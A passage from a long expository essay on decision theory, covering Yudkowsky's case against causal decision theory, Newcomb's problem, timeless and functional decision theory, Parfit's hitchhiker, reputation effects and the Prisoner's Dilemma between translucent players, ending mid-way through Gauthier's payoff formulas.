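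Yudkowsky claims only that causal agents facing such dilemmas would wish for a different rule, and says he has not shown CDT to be irrational. A causal agent who considers Newcomb's problem before the prediction reaches that preference by using CDT itself, so in that case his claim doesn't depend on whether his standard of fairness is neutral. To convince her once she is in front of the boxes, he needs to give her a reason to count the prediction among the things her decision determines.

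## The two buttons: the argument from determinative symmetry

Yudkowsky looks for this reason in a choice where nobody predicts anything. At 7 a.m. on a Monday, a causal agent named Randy can press one of two buttons. The brown button trips a lever that delivers $1,000. The orange button pops a balloon, and five seconds later $10,000 falls into his lap. Randy presses the orange button.

Randy already believed that the $10,000 would arrive, and this belief helped cause his choice. The money itself can't have caused the choice, because it arrived afterwards. As long as such beliefs are accurate, the effects of his act influence the act through his knowledge of them.

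Now suppose that the orange button also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 that would otherwise reach Randy's account on Wednesday. If he takes the deposit into account, brown is worth $1,001,000 and orange $10,000, so he presses brown. But suppose that he knows about the deposit and for some odd reason cannot take it into account. He then compares $1,000 with $10,000, presses orange and ends up $991,000 poorer than if he had pressed brown, because his deliberation left out one of the effects of his act.

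Randy has lost what Yudkowsky calls determinative symmetry. A decision has this symmetry when the agent, in making it, takes into account everything she believes it determines. In an action-determined dilemma, a causal agent's decision has it if she considers all the effects of her acts. Yudkowsky argues that in Newcomb's problem she is in Randy's position. She knows that the sort of choice she makes determines whether the predictor fills the box, but she doesn't let this knowledge influence her choice.

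### An agent nobody can outperform

Gloria has this symmetry because of how Yudkowsky constructs her. In a decision-determined dilemma, the same rule maps choices to lotteries over outcomes for every agent. Let L(d) be the lottery an agent faces if she makes choice d. Gloria knows the rule, works out the expected utility of L(d) for each d, and makes the choice with the highest expected utility. With the 90% predictor, L(one box) is worth $900,000 and L(two boxes) is worth $101,000, so she takes one box.

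Nobody can outperform Gloria in expected utility. Any rival makes some choice d and therefore gets the lottery L(d), whatever reasoning led to the choice, and Gloria picks the d for which L(d) has the highest expected utility. A rival may be luckier on a particular day but can't face a better lottery. This proof assumes that some choice is best, which is false in Satan's apple, so Gloria has no solution to that problem. It also assumes that she knows exactly how the dilemma works.

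Randy may think that Gloria one-boxes because she believes her hand affects what is in the box. Yudkowsky replies that a causal agent would need such a belief to one-box, but Gloria does not need it. She could be a short computer program that reads a description of the dilemma and looks up the best choice.

Gloria's advantage over a causal agent depends on how much warning the causal agent gets. Reena, another of Yudkowsky's characters, is a causal agent who can make binding resolutions. If she hears of Newcomb's problem before the prediction, she resolves to one-box and does as well as Gloria. If she hears only that some decision-determined dilemma is coming, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. But if she first learns of the problem after the predictor has left, she sees no point in making a resolution and averages $101,000. Gloria averages $900,000 even if she learns of it that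 late, because the predictor could foresee how she would reason.

Reena could prepare for surprises by resolving to imitate Gloria in every decision-determined dilemma she meets. Yudkowsky concludes that this would turn her into Gloria. But Soares and Fallenstein's result implies that she would leave out any dilemma in which she knew that someone had already made the prediction.

The idea of choosing a decision procedure in advance does give Yudkowsky a better defence of time-invariance, his test on which the time of a decision doesn't matter if the outcome is the same. Someone choosing a procedure for her later self, and who cares only about results, has no reason to mind whether that self decides at seven or at eight. This is true even of an evidential agent, for whom the two decisions would provide different evidence. But the defence applies only to someone still choosing a procedure,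 so it doesn't help against a causal agent already facing the boxes.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's argument against CDT can be set out like this:

1. In a decision-determined dilemma, an agent's choice determines what she can expect to receive, partly through predictions that others make before she acts.
2. A causal agent believes this, but she compares her options only by what each act would cause.
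3. So some of what she believes her decision determines has no influence on the decision, and she lacks determinative symmetry.
4. An agent who lacks it will sometimes do worse than she could have done, as Randy does, and she can foresee this.
5. An agent can have the symmetry in every decision-determined dilemma, as Gloria does, and lose nothing in action-determined ones.
6. Therefore a causal agent who expects to face such dilemmas, and who doesn't value her way of deciding for its own sake, has reason to want a different one.

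Gloria does best by definition, but a causal theorist could equally construct a rival who always performs the act with the best effects, given what is already in the boxes. No player facing the same box contents would outperform this rival either. Sjölander has a similar result for his own proposal, personal decision theory, in which people maximise a subjective model of the utility they would get from each act. He proves that the theory is optimal by his measure, but only under certain assumptions, including that the theory people follow has no direct effect on their utility. Gloria does show that an agent can choose by what her disposition determines without holding any false beliefs, but this leaves open whether she should choose that way.

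It also isn't quite true that a causal agent ignores the link between her disposition and the prediction, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. Suppose the predictor has filled 63 of the last 100 opaque boxes, and the agent can press a third button, which takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. If she ignored what she knows about herself, she would put the chance of a full box at 63% and expect to gain $215 from the bet. But a causal agent who knows that she is a two-boxer, and that the predictor is right about 90% of two-boxers, puts the chance at 10%, so she expects to lose $50 and refuses the bet.

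Her knowledge of the link therefore affects other things she does, but it can't affect whether she takes one box or two. Whatever credence the link gives her that the box is full, she expects $1,000 more from taking both. She uses the link to estimate what is in the box, but not to work out what would be in it if she chose differently. A causal theorist will say this is correct, because its contents would be the same.

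The comparison with Randy fails here. His choice is wrong even by CDT's standard, since he ignored an effect of pressing the button, but the agent in front of the boxes hasn't ignored any effect of her act. We can fault her as we fault Randy only if we already think that an agent should weigh what her disposition determines as well as what her act causes, and a causal theorist denies this.

### Does the agent control her disposition?

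*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) represents Newcomb's problem as a causal graph with arrows from the agent's disposition to both her act and the prediction. To evaluate an act, a causal agent cuts the arrow into it, as if nothing had caused it. According to the paper, she does this because her map of the problem contains no model of her own decision function. That is too strong, because an agent who refuses the $100 bet must have some model of how she decides, even if she doesn't use it to compare taking one box with taking two.

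A causal theorist can use the same graph to defend her. If a disposition causes both an act and a prediction, it doesn't follow that the act controls the prediction. The gene in Solomon's problem causes both gum chewing and abscesses, and nobody controls the gene by chewing. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the related objection that being rewarded for having a disposition doesn't make it reasonable to act on it later, and accuses Yudkowsky of confusing dispositions with choices.

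Yudkowsky can answer that by a disposition he means only which choice an agent makes. She has her genes whatever she decides, but whether she is a one-boxer depends on how her deliberation ends. This distinguishes the disposition from the gene. But on Monday the predictor could observe only her state of mind at the time, not how her deliberation would end on Tuesday. The argument switches between this earlier state, which influenced the box, and the choice, which she controls in front of the boxes. For the argument to work, a single thing must both have influenced the box and be under her control. Philosophers have looked for such a thing at an earlier time, in an earlier decision, and in the result of a computation that the agent and the predictor share.

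### Choosing as of an earlier time

Justin Fisher takes the first approach in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, which repairs an earlier theory of David Gauthier's. Theories of this kind assess dispositions to choose directly, and assess choices only through those dispositions. For each choice, Fisher identifies a critical point, the most recent earlier time that would have been a natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions. In Newcomb's problem, this point comes before the agent visits the predictor. From then on, a disposition to one-box has much better effects than a disposition to two-box, so taking one box is rational, even for an agent who had no warning. Fisher argues that his theory serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality better than CDT does. He doesn't think that intuitions about particular cases strongly favour it over CDT.

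One of Yudkowsky's two objections, which he credits to Gary Drescher, is that the predictor might have examined the world before the agent was born. Her dispositions would then have formed too late to influence the prediction, so on his reading Fisher's theory would have her take both boxes. A defender could move the critical point back, if necessary to the beginning of the universe, and count whatever existed then as already disposed to produce a one-boxer. The theory would then resemble Greene's inceptive maximisation. But it is hard to see how a time before the agent existed could be a natural opportunity to shape her dispositions, and Fisher offers guidelines for placing the critical point, not an exact rule.

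Yudkowsky's other objection is that the theory presupposes some way of choosing among dispositions and applies it from outside. If we assess dispositions to choose, why not also assess dispositions to choose dispositions? He wants a rule that leads an agent to the right choice without going back to an earlier decision. The agent in front of the boxes has a similar complaint, since she can agree that it would have been rational to become a one-boxer and still see no reason to act like one now.

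### A decision that causes the prediction

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. Spohn had defended two-boxing since the 1970s, but came to find it self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Spohn's solution separates the decision from the act. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of belief and desire that results in an intention. The decision causes the act, but it can also have other effects, as when someone's face reveals her intention. Ordinary decision models include the act but leave out the decision. He calls a model reflexive if it includes both.

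Ellery Eells, whose tickle defence came up in connection with the soda, had already used such a model to argue for two-boxing. In his model, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, and only the decision causes her act. Since she is aware of her decision, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, and she takes both boxes. Spohn removes the unknown factor and supposes that the decision itself causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box then helps cause the million to be there, so a causal agent makes that decision.

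Spohn illustrates the difference by changing the smoking lesion problem. Suppose the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking. Then a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. Spohn thinks CDT supports both this verdict and the usual one in the original problem.

To get from the reflexive model back to an ordinary one, he removes the decision from the graph and adds an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow records only that the two had a common cause, though it looks like backward causation. He stipulates that such an arrow always starts at the act, even if the act happens later, because the next step of his procedure deletes every arrow that leads into an act. Without the stipulation, the ordinary model would lose the connection and favour two-boxing. This is a reasonable way to keep the information if the decision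 caused both events, but it can have done so only if it came before the prediction.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the agent has until midnight to decide what to do the next afternoon. But a player in Newcomb's problem may not think about the boxes until the predictor has gone. Spohn suggests that she might still have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that she discovers this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that no polar bears live in Africa, and perhaps they have unconsidered commitments too. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

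Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a very different conclusion. This is a serious problem for Spohn, who himself says that if an agent envisages deciding again about the same act, her first decision was not really a decision. If she could still go either way on Tuesday, what the predictor detected on Monday was not yet a decision in Spohn's sense. His model suits a resolute agent who has already settled what to do, but it gives someone still undecided in front of the boxes no reason to one-box.

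### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's own proposal, timeless decision theory (TDT), doesn't require an early decision. He explains the idea in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. Someone could know exactly how both machines work and still not know the answer. If she hears that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even if no signal has had time to pass between them. An ordinary causal graph doesn't include this connection, because in it the displays are independent once she knows the starting state of both machines. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication itself, with arrows to both displays.

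An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, and an accurate predictor must somehow reach the same result. A timeless agent chooses as though she controlled this result wherever it occurs. If this is legitimate, it fills the gap in the symmetry argument, because the agent's deliberation on Tuesday settles the result on which the predictor's Monday forecast depended.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the later version by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the difference from CDT precise. They write the two rules as follows, leaving out observations because the agent makes none that matter here:

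- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[V | do(Act = a)]
- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)]

V is the value of the outcome, E is its expectation, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is her graph of what depends on what. The operation "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recalculates only what is downstream. CDT applies the operation to the physical act, while FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure, which is upstream of both the act and an accurate prediction.

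For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the calculations give:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, with credence p that the box is full | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |

A functional agent therefore takes one box. She can foresee this, so she is almost certain that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still shouldn't take both, because when she considers two-boxing, she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output and the prediction changing with it, in which case the box is probably empty.

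An evidential agent would calculate the same two figures, but the theories keep different correlations. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't change the colour of the one in Tokyo. FDT ignores correlations of this kind and keeps those that arise because two things depend on the output of the same function, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. The soda in the ice cream trial doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure in this way, so a functional agent holds her credence about it fixed and eats vanilla. She makes the same choices as Gloria in both dilemmas.

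Yudkowsky allows a timeless agent to be unsure whether the predictor's forecast follows her computation. Let r be her probability that the forecast always matches her output, and suppose that otherwise the two are unrelated. One-boxing then gains $999,000 with probability r and costs $1,000 with probability 1 − r, so she one-boxes if r is above 1 in 1,000. But if she knows that the predictor uses only statistics about things like her age and grades, r is zero, however accurate its record, and she takes both boxes, as Neal recommends.

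Yudkowsky claims that only his theory makes predictions that an agent can test by trying something different. Suppose a timeless agent takes both boxes once out of curiosity. She expected two-boxers to find the opaque box empty, and it probably is. A causal agent calculates that if she took one box, she would probably get nothing. But if she tries it, she probably finds a million dollars. Yudkowsky himself gives the causal theorist's reply, that in a proper test some outside force, unknown to the predictor, would press the one-box button for her. The box would then probably be empty, as she calculated. The predictor can also foresee her one-boxing out of curiosity, so she would expect a full box in that case. Since each side has an experiment that confirms its own calculation, testing doesn't settle which calculation should guide the choice.

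TDT also fails to match Gloria's perfect record when other agents respond to more than her choices. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a game in which someone submits an AI to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against timeless AIs. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Each timeless AI thinks its opponent is equally likely to be another timeless AI or the submitted one. If the submitted AI is causal, a timeless AI expects 2.5 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting, because the other timeless AIs would defect too. So it cooperates, and the causal AI defects and gets 6. A submitted timeless AI would cooperate and get 5. A timeless agent should therefore submit a causal AI, which suggests that TDT is not reflectively consistent here. Yudkowsky replies that the game is outside the class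 for which he claimed consistency, because the other AIs respond to how the submitted AI's decision depends on theirs. The reply is fair, but causal theorists defend their own theory in much the same way when they say it was never meant for Newcomb's predictor.

### Imagining a different answer

The output of a fixed procedure on a fixed input is a mathematical fact. If a functional agent's procedure yields one-boxing, then imagining that it yields two-boxing is like imagining that 123 × 456 is not 56,088. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't satisfactorily explain how to reason from such impossible suppositions. They regard this as a technical difficulty, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. Yudkowsky adds that an agent who hasn't finished deliberating doesn't yet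 know which of her options is impossible.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the difficulty goes deeper. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if a functional agent's procedure had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square. If she instead remains certain of basic arithmetic, her new beliefs may logically rule out what she is supposing. It is also unclear what else she should change, such as her beliefs about the answers her procedure gives in other dilemmas.

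Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. This is possible, since such agents exist, and it is very close to what Gloria considers. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar alternative, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, but they reject it because the predictor modelled the function she actually uses. She would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it had behaved like the different one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

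This reply is convincing against an agent who imagines replacing her function while the forecast stays the same. It is less convincing against Schwarz's suggestion, because if she had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have examined that agent instead. But she would then need to know what else would have been different about her. In Solomon's problem, an agent who supposes that she is the kind of person who avoids gum shouldn't also suppose that she lacks the gene. Whether she imagines a different output or a different self, she needs to know which facts would change with her choice and which would stay the same. FDT takes this information from the graph G, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to construct the graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

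## Parfit's hitchhiker: when other people judge what you will do

Newcomb's problem is easy to dismiss as artificial because the predictor has no obvious motive for handing out millions. A critic can say that people make decisions to bring about good effects through their acts, and that a predictor who responds to a decision before anyone has acted on it is as arbitrary as one who pays people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky thinks the best intuitive answer to this critic is a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

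In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver around is a stranger. She can't pay him now, so she promises him a large reward if he takes her home. She can't lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. She never does what she believes will be worse for her, and once she is home, paying will be worse for her. So she knows she would break her promise, the driver can tell, and she spends the night in the desert.

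Yudkowsky sets the reward at $100 and the driver's cost at $20 in food and petrol. The driver therefore gains $80 by rescuing someone who pays and loses $20 by rescuing someone who doesn't. If he cares only about money, he should stop for anyone he thinks is more than 20% likely to pay.

The driver is acting out of self-interest, not rewarding irrationality. He doesn't care whether it is rational to pay, or why the traveller would do it. Yudkowsky compares travellers to heavy black boxes, some of which produce $100 when someone takes them out of the desert while others produce nothing. Nobody who wanted money would carry the second kind. The driver has ordinary reasons of his own for caring what the traveller will do, and people judge each other in this way all the time.

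Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with higher stakes. The traveller will die if the driver leaves her, which she counts as a loss of $1,000,000. He wants $1,000 and can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If he is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, they can expect these losses:

- Payer: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Non-payer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Once in the city, a functional agent pays, but causal and evidential agents don't. The causal agent doesn't pay because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. The evidential agent already knows that she is safe, so all she would learn from paying is that she is $1,000 poorer. In Newcomb's problem she could leave the $1,000 behind because doing so was evidence that the opaque box was full, but here she chooses after learning how the prediction turned out.

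### Rational irrationality

Parfit thinks the traveller can't simply decide in the desert that she will pay. She knows that she never does what is worse for her, and she can't decide to do something that she knows she won't do. She would first have to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for her.

Parfit was testing the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself. The theory implies that the traveller should make herself trustworthy if she can, and that she acts irrationally when she gets home and pays. Parfit accepts both claims and calls this "rational irrationality".

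Parfit's main support for the idea is a case named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man drinks a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit argues that, on any plausible theory, taking the drug was rational, though the man's actions under its influence are crazy.

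Causal theorists can answer Yudkowsky's charge of reflective inconsistency by adapting Parfit's defence of the Self-interest Theory. On both theories, the traveller should become a payer before the driver judges her, but it is irrational for her to pay afterwards. Parfit holds that this doesn't make the Self-interest Theory fail in its own terms, since the theory never required anyone to remain the kind of person who breaks promises when doing so benefits them.

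Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is itself the right choice. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one were bound. In the desert, the traveller would gladly bind herself to pay, and a driver who can tell what she will do will rescue her just as readily if she would pay without being bound.

Parfit's robbery is a poor counterexample to this argument. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), a later reply to David Gauthier's view that acting on an advantageous disposition is rational, adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man's crazy acts, such as burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, therefore do nothing to drive the robber away and are side effects of the drug. But the driver in the desert is trying to find out whether the traveller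 will pay, so paying is not a side effect of the disposition that gets her home. Gloria would pay a driver who was a good enough judge, but in the robbery she would have no reason to burn any manuscripts.

Another of Parfit's examples is harder to answer. Two people who can't deceive each other share a desert island, and one of them uses a bomb to make threats. The other makes himself someone who always ignores threats, reasonably expecting that nobody will then threaten him. But in a momentary lapse, his companion threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut, and they will both die if he refuses.

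The man on the island is disposed to refuse, and this may have been the best disposition to have if such lapses were rare enough. Gauthier at first accepted that the man should refuse, but later revised his view to avoid this conclusion. Parfit finds it absurd that someone should die over a coconut because ignoring threats had once looked like a good policy. It is easier to accept that the hitchhiker should pay, because her disposition has already worked and paying costs her only $100. But anyone who says that she should pay because payers do better on average will find it hard to explain why the man on the island shouldn't refuse.

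Parfit also has a more general argument, which he credits in the later paper to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Suppose the Self-interest Theory implies that people should believe it is rational to keep their promises even when doing so is worse for them. If the theory is true, that belief is false, because it contradicts the theory. If the theory is false, its implications don't support the belief. Similarly, CDT implies that agents should become payers, but this can't establish that paying is rational, whether CDT is true or false.

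This is a good objection to anyone who tries to derive the rationality of paying from CDT alone. But Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. Given that assumption, CDT's advice to abandon CDT counts against it. Parfit rejects the assumption for theories of rationality in general, because he thinks the best theory might imply that someone should stop believing it.

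### How much influence is enough?

Real people are less transparent than Parfit's traveller. Parfit assumed complete transparency to keep the argument simple, but thought his conclusions might apply to actual people because they are partly transparent. Yudkowsky claims that there is "no minimum influence", and that CDT gives a quantitatively poor answer even if other people's treatment of an agent depends on her disposition only to a degree of 0.0001.

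Suppose the driver is a very bad judge of character. He rescues payers with probability 0.5 + e and non-payers with probability 0.5 − e, where e measures how much the traveller's disposition affects him. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to her and the reward is $100, the two dispositions have these values:

- Payer: (0.5 + e) × $999,900
- Non-payer: (0.5 − e) × $1,000,000

Being a payer gains her 2e × $1,000,000 and costs her about $50 on average, because she pays only if he rescues her. Paying is therefore the better disposition when e is above about 0.000025, or when the driver rescues payers more than about 0.005 percentage points more often than non-payers. If he wanted $1,000, e would have to be above about 0.00025, so an influence of 0.0001 would be too weak to make paying worthwhile, even for an agent who took full account of it.

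The traveller doesn't need to know e exactly. Both values change in proportion to e, so she can use her average estimate of it. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the driver reads faces well enough to make e equal to 0.1, and that otherwise he guesses at random, her average is 0.001. Because her life is at stake, even this small average is forty times what is needed to make paying a $100 reward the better disposition.

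Newcomb's problem needs a stronger influence, because the extra box is worth $1,000 whether or not the other one is full. Gloria compares the following averages:

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50.01% | $500,100 | $500,900 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |

A predictor with 50.01% accuracy does 0.0001 better than chance, which is Yudkowsky's own example of a tiny influence. Gloria takes both boxes, and so does a causal agent, so neither has reason to envy the other. The causal agent wouldn't bind herself to one-boxing even if she heard of the game before the prediction.

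Sjölander gives a general condition for problems of this form. Getting everyone to follow CDT does more good than getting them to follow a theory that recommends one-boxing if it raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than the small prize divided by the large one. With the usual prizes that ratio is 0.001, the difference between 50.05% and 49.95%.

The threshold is far below near-perfect accuracy. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. By Gloria's calculation they would be right to, since they would average $199,000 more than if they took both. Her reasoning is the same when the predictor is right 100% of the time.

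Yudkowsky concedes that the two agents may make the same choice, but claims that the causal agent still gets the numbers wrong. At 50.01% accuracy, she thinks that taking both boxes is $1,000 better, while Gloria puts the difference at $800. If someone offers an extra $900 for taking only one box, Gloria takes one box, and so would a causal agent who could bind herself before the prediction. After the prediction, the causal agent turns down the $900. An influence on the prediction that is too weak to change one choice can therefore change another with slightly different prizes.

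Yudkowsky also points to choices about how much to do, where a small difference in calculated value can produce a small difference in action, though only in some cases. Suppose the traveller can choose how much to pay, and her chance of rescue starts at 50% and rises slightly with each dollar she is disposed to pay. If paying brings her no other benefit, she should be disposed to pay nothing unless each dollar raises that chance by more than about one in two million.

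But suppose that she enjoys thanking people, and that the pleasure of paying x dollars is worth 20√x dollars to her. A causal agent would then pay $100, because beyond that each extra dollar would bring her less than a dollar's worth of pleasure. If each dollar also raised her chance of rescue by one in 100 million, the best disposition would be to pay about $104. When an agent is already balancing pleasure against money, any influence of her disposition on her chance of rescue changes the best amount to pay.

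A causal theorist can accept this arithmetic without conceding that CDT has miscalculated, because CDT assigns a value to paying after the rescue, while e affects the value of having been disposed, before the rescue, to pay. The figures show how little influence is enough to make a causal agent in the desert want to change her disposition.

They also assume that e measures the influence of the disposition itself. If the driver judges people only by their clothes, e is zero no matter how good his record is. The same is true of a Newcomb predictor who uses only age and grades.

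### Can reputation do the work?

In everyday life, people keep promises partly because others will hear if they break them. A causal theorist can argue that dispositions have no further influence once we account for reputation. If the driver looks the traveller up before stopping, he is responding to things she has already done, and CDT handles that. A causal agent pays if the trust she would lose by refusing is worth more than $100 to her. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can promise sincerely.

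Reputation can also lead a causal agent to take one box, because her choice can have an ordinary causal effect on a later prediction. Suppose she plays Newcomb's problem twice, and the predictor relies on how people have played before. Taking one box in the first game means giving up $1,000, but this is worthwhile if it raises her chance of finding the $1 million in the second game by more than 0.1 percentage points.

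Neal excludes this motive from the standard problem. He requires participants to care only about the money from a single game, not about later predictions or what other players receive. He thinks this probably means nobody can play more than once. Parfit's story is less strict, but it involves a stranger at midnight whom the traveller may never meet again. Parfit also notes that people can break some promises secretly. An agent who keeps her word only to protect her reputation will break those promises, and someone who can read her will know that she will.

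Repeating the game helps a causal agent only if her earlier choices affect the later predictions. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, whatever they did in earlier games. If someone takes one box in five games and both in the sixth, the opaque box in the sixth game is still 90% likely to be empty. With this predictor, a causal agent has no reason to build a record of taking one box, so she takes both boxes every time.

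A causal agent may have no reason to take one box even if the predictor pays attention to her record. Suppose there are exactly five games. In the fifth, her choice cannot affect any later prediction, so she will take both boxes. The predictor can work this out and will leave the last box empty, even if she took one box in the first four games. She then has nothing to gain by taking one box in the fourth game, which the predictor can also work out, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier game. If the predictor follows it correctly, she ends up with $5,000, while someone who takes one box every time gets $5,000,000.

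The argument holds even if she doesn't know how many games there will be, as long as everyone knows of some limit, however large. But it requires the predictor to stay certain that she will reason this way to the end. If taking one box in the early games could make the predictor doubt this, she would again have a causal reason to do so.

She does well against a predictor who looks only at her past choices. Suppose it fills the box in the first game and afterwards assumes that she will repeat her last choice. She takes one box four times and both boxes in the last game, for a total of $5,001,000, which is $1,000 more than the constant one-boxer gets. Yudkowsky agrees that a causal agent must win when other people respond only to past acts. She fails in the five-game version because the predictor there anticipates a thought she hasn't had yet.

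Reputation is therefore a complete defence only if her past actions are other people's only evidence of what she will do. This seems unlikely when people meet face to face. The driver might look up the traveller's history and also notice that she stammers when she mentions the money.

### Blushes and self-deception

Yudkowsky imagines the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read tiny facial movements. Ekman is a real person, so a decision theory should work for an agent who meets him. Sjölander similarly suggests that the theory an agent follows might affect what someone predicts about her through her body language and eye movements.

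A causal agent with complete control over her face could treat her expression as one more act and choose whichever expression worked best. But a sensible driver who knew she had this control would ignore her face. Most people have only partial control, so their faces show some of what they intend.

This makes the case realistic but not strictly decision-determined, because a blush depends on more than whether the traveller will pay. Two people who would both pay may blush to different degrees because they reason differently. Someone else may sincerely believe that she will pay, look honest, and then change her mind when she gets home. The driver's decision therefore depends partly on how people think and what they believe about themselves. Yudkowsky calls such a case decision-contaminated because the agent's choice has some influence on the outcome, but so do other facts about the agent.

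Yudkowsky defined Gloria only for decision-determined dilemmas, so he says she would answer "not applicable" to a case like this unless the driver were an ideal predictor. The proof that nobody can outperform her also fails here. If the driver judges travellers only by whether they believe they will pay, and a traveller's life counts as $1,000,000, an honest payer ends up with $999,900, while a self-deceiver who believes she will pay and then doesn't keeps the full $1,000,000.

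Parfit ruled this out by assuming that the traveller would believe herself trustworthy only if she was. Yudkowsky instead argues that if people could deceive themselves at will, a wise driver would ignore their beliefs and look for other signs of what they were going to do. This would bring the case closer to a decision-determined one, but only to the extent that the driver predicted their actions correctly.

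The charge of reflective inconsistency holds despite the contamination. If the driver can read her even slightly and her life is at stake, a causal agent would still rather have a different way of making decisions. But she may not want to become like Gloria. If she thinks the driver is better at detecting insincerity than at predicting what people do, she will prefer to become someone who makes the promise sincerely and then breaks it.

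## The Prisoner's Dilemma between players who can partly read each other

In Parfit's case, only the driver has to judge the other person. When both people must judge each other, the standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
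|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Each player gains 1/3 by defecting, whatever the other does. Two causal agents therefore defect and get 1/3 each, although they would get 2/3 each if both cooperated.

### Playing against a copy

A causal agent defects even against an exact copy of herself, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example. With the payoffs above, each gets 1/3, although the two are bound to choose alike and would get 2/3 each by cooperating. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the reasoning that would lead copies to cooperate "superrationality", and Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as a formal version of it.

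The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains how closely this game resembles Newcomb's problem. In one version, each player either gives the other $1,000,000 or takes $1,000 for herself. A player who gives ends up with $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on the other player's choice, and a player who takes ends up with $1,001,000 or $1,000. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. David Lewis used this link to argue that situations where causal and evidential decision theory disagree are not so unusual.

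Suppose the other player, who need not be a perfect copy of the agent, makes the same choice as the agent with probability s, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs in the table, an evidential agent values cooperating at s × 2/3 and defecting at s × 1/3 + (1 − s) × 1, so she cooperates if s is above 3/4. A functional agent uses the same threshold, but only if the choices match because the players decide in similar ways. Real twins cooperate more often than strangers, though the encyclopedia entry gives no evidence that this argument is the reason.

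### Gauthier's condition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier considered translucent players, whose dispositions others can often but not always detect, and compared two dispositions they might have. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for her, so she defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be like her and defects against everyone else.

*Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 2020) examines two arguments that Gauthier discussed about fully transparent players. The first favours straightforward maximisation because, given any fixed chance that others will cooperate, a player does better if she is ready to exploit them. Gauthier rejected this argument because the chance depends on her disposition. People who can see it will cooperate only if she is a constrained maximiser. This resembles the dispute over Newcomb's problem,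 but here the question is which disposition to have before others read it. Since her disposition causally influences what they do, a causal agent can agree with Gauthier.

For translucent players, the answer depends on how often they make mistakes. Let a player get 1 for exploiting someone, u'' for mutual cooperation, u' for mutual defection and 0 when the other player exploits her. Constrained maximisers make up a share r of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes the other for one of her own kind with probability q, and the other exploits her. In all other cases both players defect. The two dispositions then have these expected payoffs:

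- Constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'
- Straightforward: u' + rq(1 − u')

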